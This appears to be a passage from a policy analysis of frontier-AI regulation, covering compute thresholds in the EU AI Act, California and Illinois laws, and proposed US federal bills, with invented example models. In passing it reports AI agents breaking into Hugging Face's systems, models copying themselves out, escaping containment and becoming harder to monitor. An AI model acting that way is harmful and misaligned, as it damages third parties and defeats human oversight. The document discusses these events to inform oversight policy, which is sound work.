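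Requiring a company to meet both conditions is sensible for duties this expensive, and would put few small companies at risk. But the two conditions in SB 27 are not really separate, because the $1 billion includes only research on models above 10^25 FLOP. A company that spent $3 billion on research, but $2.2 billion of it on models just below that threshold, would have a counted total of $0.8 billion and would not be covered. Lifland and colleagues worry that companies could do this without giving up much, because better methods probably already let a newly trained model below 10^25 outperform the larger models of several months earlier. The limit on research computing and the waiting period also exempt models below 10^25, so even a company covered by the law could avoid them by moving its research to smaller models.

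This criticism comes from supporters of the bill. Lifland and colleagues, who want to slow AI development and have advised one of the bill's co-sponsors, recommend removing or revising the exemption for smaller models. The spending test needs a similar change. If the $1 billion included all of a company's research on general-purpose AI, whatever the size of the models, a developer could no longer avoid regulation by making its models smaller. It would have to spend less on research, which few companies would do for that reason alone.

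## How the EU AI Act joins a compute threshold to evaluation

The EU's AI Act combines a compute threshold with other evidence. A company whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP can argue that the model does not belong in the strictest category. The European Commission can also put a model in that category when its compute is below the threshold.

### A presumption about capability

The strictest category is for general-purpose models with systemic risk. Under *Article 51* of the act, a model belongs in this category if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Compute serves only as evidence of high-impact capabilities. If training took more than 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that the model has them unless the provider (the company that puts the model on the market) shows otherwise.

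The act defines these capabilities as ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. In its guidelines of July 2025, the European Commission treats this as a moving standard, so a model that qualifies today might not qualify if a company released it two years from now. The 10^25 figure, however, stays the same until the Commission changes it.

Article 51 also mentions benchmarks, so test results could in principle put a model in the category without any compute figure. But the Commission first has to specify the tests in a delegated act, which is secondary legislation that the European Parliament or national governments can block. It had not done so when it wrote the guidelines, so only compute obliged the developer of a new model to notify anyone.

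Under *Article 52* in the Commission's text, the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission after the model reaches the compute threshold or the provider learns that it will. Under the guidelines, providers should estimate the total training compute before the main training run starts. The notification should give the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and explain the method.

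The Commission therefore receives the compute figure that California's SB 53 does not require, but the public might not see it. Under Article 52, the Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets, but the article does not mention publishing the notifications or the arguments of providers that want an exception. Outsiders might learn that a provider won an exception only by noticing that a large model is missing from the list.

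### What each layer requires

| Layer | What brings a company in | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | A broadly capable model, with 10^23 FLOP as an indication | Technical documentation, copyright policy, public summary of training data | 2 August 2025 |
| Models with systemic risk | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | All of the above, plus evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | 2 August 2025 |
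| Chatbots and some other systems | How the system interacts with people | Telling people that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk systems | Use, such as hiring or education | Registration and, for some users, an assessment of effects on fundamental rights | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products |

*Article 53* of the Commission's text sets out the duties for all general-purpose models. The provider must keep technical documentation, including its own test results, and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The AI Office can therefore ask for test results for a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, although the article does not require any particular test. The provider must give other information to companies that build on the model, so that a firm making a hiring tool, for example, knows the model's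 limitations.

The public receives only the summary of training data, which must be "sufficiently detailed" and follow an official template. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported in August 2026 that many developers had published very little or nothing. This suggests that even a simple disclosure duty needs enforcement.

Providers of free, open-source models don't have to prepare the technical documentation unless the model has systemic risk. The reasoning is that anyone can inspect the published weights. But weights reveal little about the training data, so providers must still publish a summary of that data. A compute threshold misses strong models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, and because of the exemption, the AI Office may also have no test results for the open ones.

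Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* reproduces a duty to evaluate models with systemic risk using standardised, up-to-date methods. The provider must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks. There is no passing score, but a provider that finds a serious risk must do more than one that finds none. The duty is therefore partly evaluation-based, although the provider runs the tests and is the first to judge the results.

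Providers must also report serious incidents. Under the guidelines, these include serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its hardware, such as theft of the parameters or a model copying itself out. This is more specific than the act's general definition, but whether it covers a model that breaks into another company's systems, as happened at Hugging Face, is still arguable.

The rules for high-risk systems do not depend on compute. Providers must register these systems in an EU database, according to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a commentary on the act. Public authorities, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or price insurance, must assess the effects on fundamental rights before using a high-risk system.

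The Digital Omnibus, the law that amended the act in 2026, delayed that protection by postponing the high-risk rules to the dates in the table, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. It also banned, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The Omnibus left Articles 51, 52 and 53 unchanged, so the Commission could fine developers of the largest models 16 months before the rules on hiring tools begin. Critics who think compute draws attention away from people already harmed by simpler systems can fairly cite this timing, although the act contains both kinds of rule.

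### The Code of Practice

Article 55 does not specify what a good evaluation involves, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, supplies much of the detail. It has chapters on transparency and copyright for all general-purpose models, and one on safety and security for the most advanced. Under the safety chapter, a provider decides in advance how much risk it will accept, tests the model against that standard and sends the AI Office a report. The provider sets its own limits, as large developers do in California, but a regulator sees the reasoning for each model.

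Signing the code is voluntary. The Commission mainly checks whether a signatory is following the code, and may reduce a fine for a company that has done so. A company that does not sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act, for instance by comparing its measures with the code's one by one. It can also expect more requests for information and for access to its models. The code is a stopgap until Europe has formal technical standards. Unlike the code, those standards will create a legal presumption that a company following them complies with the Act.

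OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral had all signed the code of practice by August 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it gets no such benefit on transparency or copyright. PPC Land reports in *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* that Meta refused to sign. Meta still has the same legal duties.

### What counts towards 10^25

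The guidelines tell providers to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, with some exceptions:

| Include | Leave out |
|---|---|
| The main training run, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Safety tests and other evaluations |
| Generating private synthetic data, even the samples the company discards | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training earlier models whose weights the company merges into the new one | Training a teacher model for distillation |
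| | Training models that grade answers |
| | Exploratory research and failed experiments |
| | Repeating calculations to save memory |

These rules settle several questions that the American laws leave open. For example, a company that repeats calculations to save memory does not have to report a higher total.

The distillation rule is generous because it leaves out the compute used to train the teacher model. Suppose a company spends 5 × 10^25 FLOP training a teacher, 10^24 generating private text with it, and 6 × 10^24 training a smaller model on that text. The smaller model's total is 7 × 10^24, which is below the threshold, although the model depends on a teacher far above it. If the company also sells the teacher, the act covers the teacher separately. If it keeps the teacher in-house, coverage is less certain. The guidelines treat a model as being on the market when internal processes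 that use it are essential to a product, and lawyers could argue about whether producing training data qualifies.

A provider's compute estimate only has to be accurate to within 30 percent, in the provider's best judgement. That seems reasonable for a figure a company calculates before training, but it means that a model with a reported total between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 10^25 could actually be above the threshold.

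A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the original model had systemic risk, the law presumes that the modified one does too, and the new provider must notify the Commission and meet the Article 55 duties. The threshold is relative because training a larger model on the same amount of extra data takes more compute.

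The guidelines acknowledge that few modifications currently reach a third. This is a problem because reasoning training can greatly improve a model with much less compute. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI turned GPT-4o into the much stronger o1 with less than 10 percent extra compute. A company that made a similar improvement to another company's model would be well below a third. But the one-third figure is only an indication. The criterion is whether the modification significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, so the Commission could still use test results to argue that it did.

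### A small model with strong results

Suppose a company trains a model called Wren, with 70 billion parameters, on 19 trillion tokens. By the six-times formula, training takes about 8 × 10^24 FLOP. This is well above the indicative threshold for a general-purpose model, so the provider must prepare the documentation and publish a training-data summary. It is also 20 percent below the systemic-risk threshold, so the provider does not have to notify the European Commission.

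With a 30 percent error, Wren's true total could be as high as 1.04 × 10^25, and people might not know that it was above the threshold. The provider also has to keep counting compute after release, because the guidelines treat its own later training as part of the same model. If reinforcement learning added more than a quarter to the estimated total, Wren would cross 10^25 and the provider would have to notify the Commission.

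Now suppose that Wren matches the best models on demanding tests and that 12,000 European businesses register to use it. The provider still has nothing to file. The Commission would have to notice Wren itself or receive an alert from its scientific panel, a group of independent experts. It could then consider designating the model under the criteria in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*:

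- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or related figures such as cost and energy use
- the kinds of input and output
- benchmark results, including the model's autonomy and access to tools
- reach in the EU market
- the number of registered end users

The law presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Wren meets that threshold, but reach is only one criterion in the overall assessment the Commission must still make. Wren's size and compute are unremarkable. Its test results are much better evidence of what it can do, and together with its reach they would make a strong case for designation.

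The heavier duties would begin when the Commission informed the provider of its decision. If that happened on 1 March 2027, the provider could ask for a reassessment from 1 September, but only with detailed new reasons. It might argue that much stronger models had appeared since March, because the standard changes over time. If the Commission kept the designation, the provider would have to wait another six months to ask again.

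This would all be harder if Wren were free to download. Its provider might not have to keep test results for the AI Office. People who download a model also do not necessarily register, so the official count of business users could be low even if the model were very widely used.

The end-user criterion has no numerical threshold. A companion chatbot with millions of European users would rate highly on it, but popularity alone may be weak grounds for designation, because the act defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities.

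### A large model with weak results

Another company plans to train Mammoth, an invented model with 150 billion parameters, on 22 trillion tokens of repetitive, poorly filtered text. Training will take about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The company calculates this before training and has two weeks to notify the Commission.

The company must submit any argument for an exception with its notification, so it may have to describe the abilities of a model that does not exist yet. It could train several small versions and forecast Mammoth's test scores from theirs. The guidelines also advise it to describe the model's design, data and expected use of tools. The burden of proof is on the company, and the Commission looks for arguments "manifestly calling into question" the presumption. The Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold, and Mammoth's training compute will be twice the threshold.

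A provider cannot escape the duty to test its safety filters by asserting that they work. The Commission reasons that a model with dangerous abilities still poses a systemic risk when it has filters, and that the filters are part of how the provider must manage that risk.

The Article 55 duties apply while the Commission considers the company's arguments. Mammoth will cross 10^25 halfway through its training run, and Article 52 sets no deadline for a decision. If the Commission intends to reject the arguments, the company can see a draft and respond. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end when it informs the company. The company must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, for instance if reasoning training makes Mammoth much more capable.

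A company that expects its model to test well has no honest argument to make when it notifies the Commission. If the model then tests badly, Article 52 does not mention a later opportunity to make one. Only providers whose models the Commission has designated have the right to ask for reassessment after six months. The Commission could presumably still consider the new evidence, but a clear right to present final test results would be fairer.

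Both providers would avoid duties if their models appeared weaker. Mammoth's developer could test it with poor instructions or too few tools, and Wren's could keep its best results private. But companies also have a commercial reason to present their models as strong, and they can hardly tell customers that a model is among the best in the world while telling the Commission the opposite. The Commission can also now test a model itself.

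### Enforcement since August 2026

Besides the power to fine providers, the Commission gained powers on 2 August 2026 to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and order corrective measures (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler describes the AI Office's earlier approach as very cooperative.

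Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the questions covered how companies protect models from theft by humans or AI, and how much access they give outside evaluators. The Commission also asked how companies monitor models after release. Separately, it sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies, including developers that had not published the training-data form. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send a second one and then impose a fine.

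After the summer's break-ins by AI agents, the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, mentioned its strongest power, saying on 11 September that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. SB 53 gives California's office no express power to ask such follow-up questions.

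The AI Office has few people for this work. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that its evaluation unit had 36 staff, or three for each of the 12 developers on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models above 10^25 FLOP. Pour Demain, a think tank, has recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

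Pour Demain also joined other groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers in an open letter to EU leaders. According to Uuk's summary, they object that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to verify compute use and evaluation results. The objection applies to both the compute threshold and evaluation, because a provider could understate its compute to avoid notification or understate its model's abilities to win an exception. A small office would struggle to catch either without testing models and inspecting records itself.

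### The argument over the number

Recital 111 of the AI Act calls 10^25 an "initial threshold", which the European Commission should supplement with benchmarks and adjust as algorithms and hardware improve. The recital doesn't specify whether those improvements should raise or lower the threshold. It was still 10^25 in July 2026.

Some critics, including David Sacks, think the 10^25 threshold is too low. His worry about smaller rivals is more serious in Europe, because the act has no revenue or spending condition. A start-up that trains one model above the threshold must meet the Article 55 duties or get an exception. The guidelines say that enforcement will take into account the difficulties of companies that had not released such a model before August 2025, but these companies are not exempt.

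The threshold also fits the act's definition less well as more models cross it. If about as many models exceed 10^25 by 2028 as Kumar and Manning forecast, most of them could not be among the most advanced in the world. Article 52 allows exceptions only "exceptionally", but the Commission might have to grant them routinely.

Those who want to keep the threshold at 10^25 can point to the models a higher one would miss. By CSIS's count from May 2026, a tenfold increase would have removed the presumption from most of the models above the threshold. The increase would also have removed the presumption from most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, if they were above 10^25.

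A threshold that is too low is probably easier to correct than one that is too high. If it is too low, the developer of a weak model knows that the model has crossed it, holds the evidence that the model is weak and has a reason to present it. If it is too high, the Commission has to discover a strong model on its own, as it would with Wren. A small company would still have to pay for tests and lawyers to correct a threshold that is too low, so a simpler procedure for obvious cases would help.

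The Commission can also add benchmarks to the compute threshold without returning to the full legislative process. It could then raise the threshold and still require developers to notify it of models below it that score well on the benchmarks. The difficulty would be choosing benchmarks that developers can run cheaply and replacing them before most new models pass.

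## Proposals for a combined regime in the United States

Illinois has come closest among American states to Europe's combination of a compute threshold and evaluation, because its SB 315 will require yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028. In the second half of 2026, California legislators, members of Congress and Anthropic all proposed going further. Their proposals differ in which developers they cover, who evaluates the models, what the public learns, and what the government can do after a bad result.

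Three of the designs are federal bills, none of which has passed. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, seven weeks after publishing a longer discussion draft of it, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Trahan has since revised the bill, but Obernolte has not yet sponsored the new version. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy outlined the SAFE AI Act in November (Sara Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. Each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

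California's newest proposal is Assembly Bill 1 (AB 1), the ASSURE Act, which Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced in early December. The state's Department of Justice is a co-sponsor. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, summarizes the bill as SB 53 with evaluators inside the companies, real enforcement and a threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

| Design | Developers or models covered | Who evaluates | What a bad result permits |
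|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (enacted) | Audits for developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue | Independent auditor | The audit can show a breach of the law, but does not test whether the model is safe |
| California AB 1 | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Evaluators inside the company | Emergency shutdown |
| Anthropic's draft | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Evaluators that certify themselves | The Commerce Department can ask a court to block the model |
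| FRONTIER Act, July text | Models above 10^26 operations, with heavier duties for richer developers | Auditors, plus licensed organisations for the very largest developers | Temporary order from the Commerce Secretary |
| SAFE AI Act | Frontier models | Government evaluators inside the company | The Commerce Secretary can block release |
| MONITOR Act | Advanced models | Independent organisations | The regulator can refuse approval for release |

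### Coverage by compute and by money

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses a compute threshold and a spending test for different purposes. The law covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and their revenue and spending over the previous three years determine how much they have to do.

| Tier | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main added duties |
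|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Transparency reports and incident reports |
| Large | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion | Published safety framework, yearly audit, registration |
| Very large | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed organisation |

The July text avoids some of the accounting disputes that a spending test can cause, because it counts money when a company pays or owes it, regardless of how the company records it. A company could still dispute how much of a data centre is for developing AI and how much is for serving customers.

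The earlier discussion draft tested for revenue of more than $500 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The new test is better at identifying rich companies that sell little, but a laboratory that had spent $12 billion in three years and earned only $40 million would still be in the lowest tier.

A more serious weakness is that the responsible official could raise the thresholds but never lower them. The official would have to review them at least every two years and consider gains in algorithmic efficiency, which are a reason to lower a compute threshold. If most strong models turned out to need only 5 × 10^25 operations, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them. AB 1, with its threshold of 10^25, would cover them from the start.

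### Checking promises and checking safety

The Illinois audit checks only compliance, so a developer with an undemanding safety framework could pass it and still release a dangerous model. FRONTIER's yearly audit of large developers has the same limitation.

For the largest developers, the July text adds independent verification organisations (IVOs). The Commerce Department would license them to assess whether a developer's safeguards were adequate. The standard is that a model's anticipated benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of probability and size.

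That standard is sensible but hard to apply. Suppose a model would bring $20 billion in benefits but might cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected cost equals the benefits if the chance of disaster is 1 in 50, so the model passes only if the chance is lower. A trial with 153 novices could not settle whether AI helped them with laboratory work, so an evaluator could hardly be confident about which side of 1 in 50 a model is on. In doubtful cases, the verdict would depend heavily on the evaluator's judgement.

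California has begun to organise independent evaluation of AI. According to the Governor of California, SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state registry of auditors that check compliance with state law, and sets standards for their independence. Neither description is limited to large models, so these organisations could presumably examine both companion chatbots and frontier models. Proposals in the state's November report would make such testing mandatory and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

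Under the SAFE AI Act, government staff would work inside the companies and test models both before internal use and before release. Testing before internal use matters because at least one of the models that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (September 2026) called independent monitors inside companies one of the most promising suggestions he had heard. His MONITOR Act would rely on independent organisations to carry out the evaluations.

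Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. None of the three federal bills will be law by then, so the auditors will start without the licensing rules or common standards that some of the bills would provide.

### What the public would learn

FRONTIER's July text would give outsiders more information than SB 53 does. Large developers would have to publish their yearly audit reports, but they could redact trade secrets and details that might endanger security, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports. The Commerce Department would also keep a public registry of large developers, so people could see which companies had registered, which they cannot do in California.

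The bill also defines a critical safety incident more broadly than SB 53. Loss of control of a frontier model counts even if nobody is hurt, whereas SB 53 requires a death or injury. The attack on Hugging Face would very probably have qualified if one of the models involved was trained with more than 10^26 operations. The developer would report to the Commerce Department, so the public might still have to wait for an account of what happened.

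### Who has to persuade whom

The federal proposals differ most in what the government must do to stop a model. Under the MONITOR Act, a developer would have to persuade the regulator to approve an advanced model before releasing it. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Under the SAFE AI Act, the government would set safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

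FRONTIER puts more of the burden on the government. An IVO that found an "imminent catastrophic risk" would have to alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then restrict the model's development, release or internal use, initially for up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and could continue beyond that only with a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order.

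The July text defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. A Secretary could argue that any model posing such a risk today qualifies. A developer would argue for the ordinary meaning of "imminent", which seems very demanding, since a model might add to the risk of a pandemic for years without making one likely next week. A court would probably have to decide.

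Anthropic's leaked draft bill would require the government to go to court before blocking a model. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the Commerce Department could seek to block a model only for a foreseeable and imminent risk that meets the same minimum levels of damage and casualties as California's law. Hashim adds that the court would decide without deferring to the department or to the independent evaluators. It would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the court to weigh the harm from leaving the model available.

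The critics have the stronger case on speed. If a developer is about to publish a model's weights, a two-week court hearing may come too late, because nobody can recall the copies. Still, Anthropic reasonably worries that officials might use a shutdown power to punish a company they dislike. FRONTIER handles both problems better by letting the government act quickly but requiring it to justify itself soon afterward. Hashim also found that Anthropic's draft improves on FRONTIER in some areas, including its rules on company security and on models that escape containment.

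The SAFE AI Act would grant the widest powers of the proposals. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, and would let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. Emergency powers would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect 18 months after passage, or around July 2028 if Congress passed the bill in January 2027.

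### A regime in five steps

None of these designs is meant to protect the users of an ordinary chatbot. Even Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media, which signed a September letter to the Senate published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), asked mainly for binding standards and independent audits of advanced AI. The letter lists child chatbot safety among other measures that deserve attention. A legislature could join the frontier proposals to consumer rules in this way:

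1. Consumer rules cover every system according to its use, whatever its size. A company that offers a companion chatbot, for example, has to test how it responds to users in crisis and keep records of complaints.
2. A developer notifies the regulator when it plans a model above 10^25 FLOP or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. It publishes a basic report and discloses the compute and main test results of its leading models, including smaller ones.
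3. Evaluators run short tests on those models. They also test other models after worrying incidents, patterns of complaints or unexpectedly strong results, and reserve long studies for models that do badly or are hard to judge.
4. The results determine the safeguards. A model with a dangerous ability might need better protection for its weights and a fix before release, while a harmless one needs nothing more.
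5. Each year, the regulator uses the results to decide whether to move the compute and spending lines.

Meeting either criterion is enough to trigger the second step, because its duties are inexpensive. A small start-up could cross the compute threshold, so public funds should pay for the first round of tests. Otherwise, a start-up that filed the inexpensive notice would immediately have to pay for an expensive evaluation.

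The fourth step has to allow for uncertain results. A regulator could require temporary precautions while evaluators repeat a test, and drop them if the worry proves unfounded. It should use its power to stop a model only on strong evidence or in an emergency.

The last step needs a random sample of models. Suppose 200 models lie just below the compute line, and the regulator has tested ten of them after incidents and found a dangerous ability in four. It chose those ten because they had caused concern, so it can't conclude that 40 percent of all 200 have the ability. If it also tests 20 at random and finds the ability in one, its best estimate is 5 percent, or ten models, although the true number could plausibly be as high as 50.

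If disclosure costs $0.5 million per model, covering all 200 would cost $100 million, or about $10 million per dangerous model, using the best estimate of how many are dangerous. The legislature can decide whether that is worth paying, but without the random tests it would have to guess at the benefit.

### Three invented systems

Juniper is a companion chatbot with 400,000 users, many of them teenagers. Its model has 8 billion parameters, and the company trained it on 6 trillion tokens. Multiplying parameters by tokens by six gives an estimated training compute of about 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly one thirty-fifth of the compute threshold. The consumer rules cover Juniper because of how it is used.

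In 1,000 simulated conversations where a user hints at suicide, Juniper responds badly in 40. If users have 50,000 such conversations a year, that rate would mean about 2,000 bad responses. The company must fix the fault before it can offer Juniper to minors.

Without the consumer rules, Juniper's company would have no advance obligations to the regulator. Complaints might eventually lead to an evaluation, but by then users would probably have been hurt. Evaluators who looked only for help with weapons or cyberattacks would find nothing wrong.

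Sable is a general-purpose model that performs about as well as the best models. It has 60 billion active parameters, and its developer trained it on 25 trillion tokens, which took about 9 × 10^24 FLOP. The developer spends $400 million a year on research. Both the training compute and the research spending are below their thresholds.

Six months after release, a web hosting company reports that intruders used Sable to find flaws in its software. Evaluators test the model and find that it matches much larger models at this task. Its developer must restrict the capability and protect the weights, and the result becomes evidence for lowering the compute threshold. Without evaluation triggered by incidents, the regulator might have had no reason to examine Sable until its developer built a larger model.

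The incident route is an imperfect backup because someone had to suffer a break-in first. The safeguards would do little if Sable's weights were already free to download. A company spending $3 billion a year would have had to report the same model's test results under the second step, which is a good reason to have a spending threshold alongside the compute threshold. Short tests of popular smaller models might also have found the problem sooner.

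Isobar is a weather model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, twenty times the compute threshold. Its developer files a short report, and evaluators confirm that the model can forecast storms but cannot write software or give advice about pathogens, so it needs no special safeguards. If safeguards depended on compute instead of evaluation results, the developer might have to protect a weather model as heavily as one that could help build a weapon.

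FRONTIER's July text would probably exclude Isobar, because it covers only models "designed for generality of output". That would save the developer some paperwork, but narrow abilities can be dangerous. If the developer had used the same compute to train a model that designs viruses, an exemption for narrow models might cover it too. A short test can distinguish the two models better than a definition written years earlier. The evaluators would need to choose biology tests, since the virus model might fail every general test of knowledge or programming.

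### Duplicated duties

By 2028, a large developer could have an Illinois auditor checking its framework, California evaluators in its offices and federal evaluators testing the same models. Each might ask for similar records in a different form. Federal lawmakers have often proposed overriding state laws to solve this. The discussion draft behind FRONTIER, for example, would override state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

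Overriding state laws would give up too much if the federal rules are weak or slow to take effect. The current versions of FRONTIER, SAFE and MONITOR would all leave stronger state laws in place. Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling". Congress could preserve those state laws and still save companies time by requiring states to accept a common report, while allowing them to ask further questions.

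A company that builds a chatbot on another company's frontier model can reuse the developer's test results. It would still have to test its own product, because the developer may never have seen the character or instructions that cause harm.

Some duplication is useful. If two evaluators each miss one dangerous model in five, and their errors are unrelated, both will miss only one in 25. The second evaluator would add much less if both used the same tests, so regulators should avoid paying for the same evaluation twice.

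One argument for delaying the evaluation duties is that AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow, which is why AEI regards mandatory transparency as the right starting point. This is a good reason not to write particular tests into a statute, but a weaker argument against a duty to evaluate. The law can fix who must take part and what powers the regulator has, while the regulator changes the tests as needed.

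### Auditors who need their clients

An auditor that depends on a developer for its income has a reason to be lenient. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but could certify themselves, and a developer could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available", as Hashim reported.

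A fixed fee does not solve that problem, because the developer can hire a different auditor the next year. The market would also be tiny. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier laboratories. If they were the only possible clients, an auditor that lost one would lose about a fifth of its market.

Under FRONTIER's July text, verification organisations would have to show that they were independent of the industry and disclose their funding. An organisation could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a suitable fix. This would discourage leniency, though it might also encourage evaluators to list every conceivable problem to protect themselves. Congress's audit office would report each year on whether the market was still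 independent.

A simpler remedy would have the regulator choose the evaluator and pay it from a levy on all large developers. A company then couldn't reward a lenient evaluator with another contract. The SAFE AI Act's government evaluators would remove this commercial incentive altogether, but they could face political pressure, so companies and the public would need a way to challenge their findings.

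### Agencies without enough experts

Government evaluation depends on the government's ability to hire evaluators. The Institute for Security and Technology reviewed a framework that would require CAISI to evaluate models before release but let developers release them if CAISI missed a deadline. The institute concluded that the requirement would be only as strong as the agency's capacity. CAISI would need enough people and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

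Suppose five developers each release six models a year, and one team needs four weeks to evaluate a model. A team that works 48 weeks a year can evaluate 12 of the 30 models. The other 18 would go on sale when their deadlines passed, without the evaluation the law required. Three teams could handle all 30. But even a well-funded regulator might struggle to keep them, because AI companies want the same people and can pay them more.

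The rule for models whose evaluation is unfinished at the deadline matters almost as much as staffing. If these models can go on sale anyway, developers gain by answering evaluators slowly, but if they must wait indefinitely, a staff shortage blocks their release even though no one decided to ban them. A regulator could instead allow a limited release with temporary safeguards, and pause the review period whenever the developer is late with records.

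The institute thinks government-run assessment of frontier laboratories could be faster and more independent than building a new private industry of assessors, because there are only about five such laboratories. Private organisations may still be needed to assess consumer products, which are far more numerous. The same agency need not do both jobs, since experts in teenage mental health and experts in cyberattacks would look for very different evidence.

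The institute also identifies liability for severe harms as a backstop, as long as the law does not give developers blanket protection from it. A developer that might have to pay for a disaster has a reason to test carefully even when the agency is short of staff. But liability cannot replace evaluation, because the largest disasters could cost more than the developer is worth.
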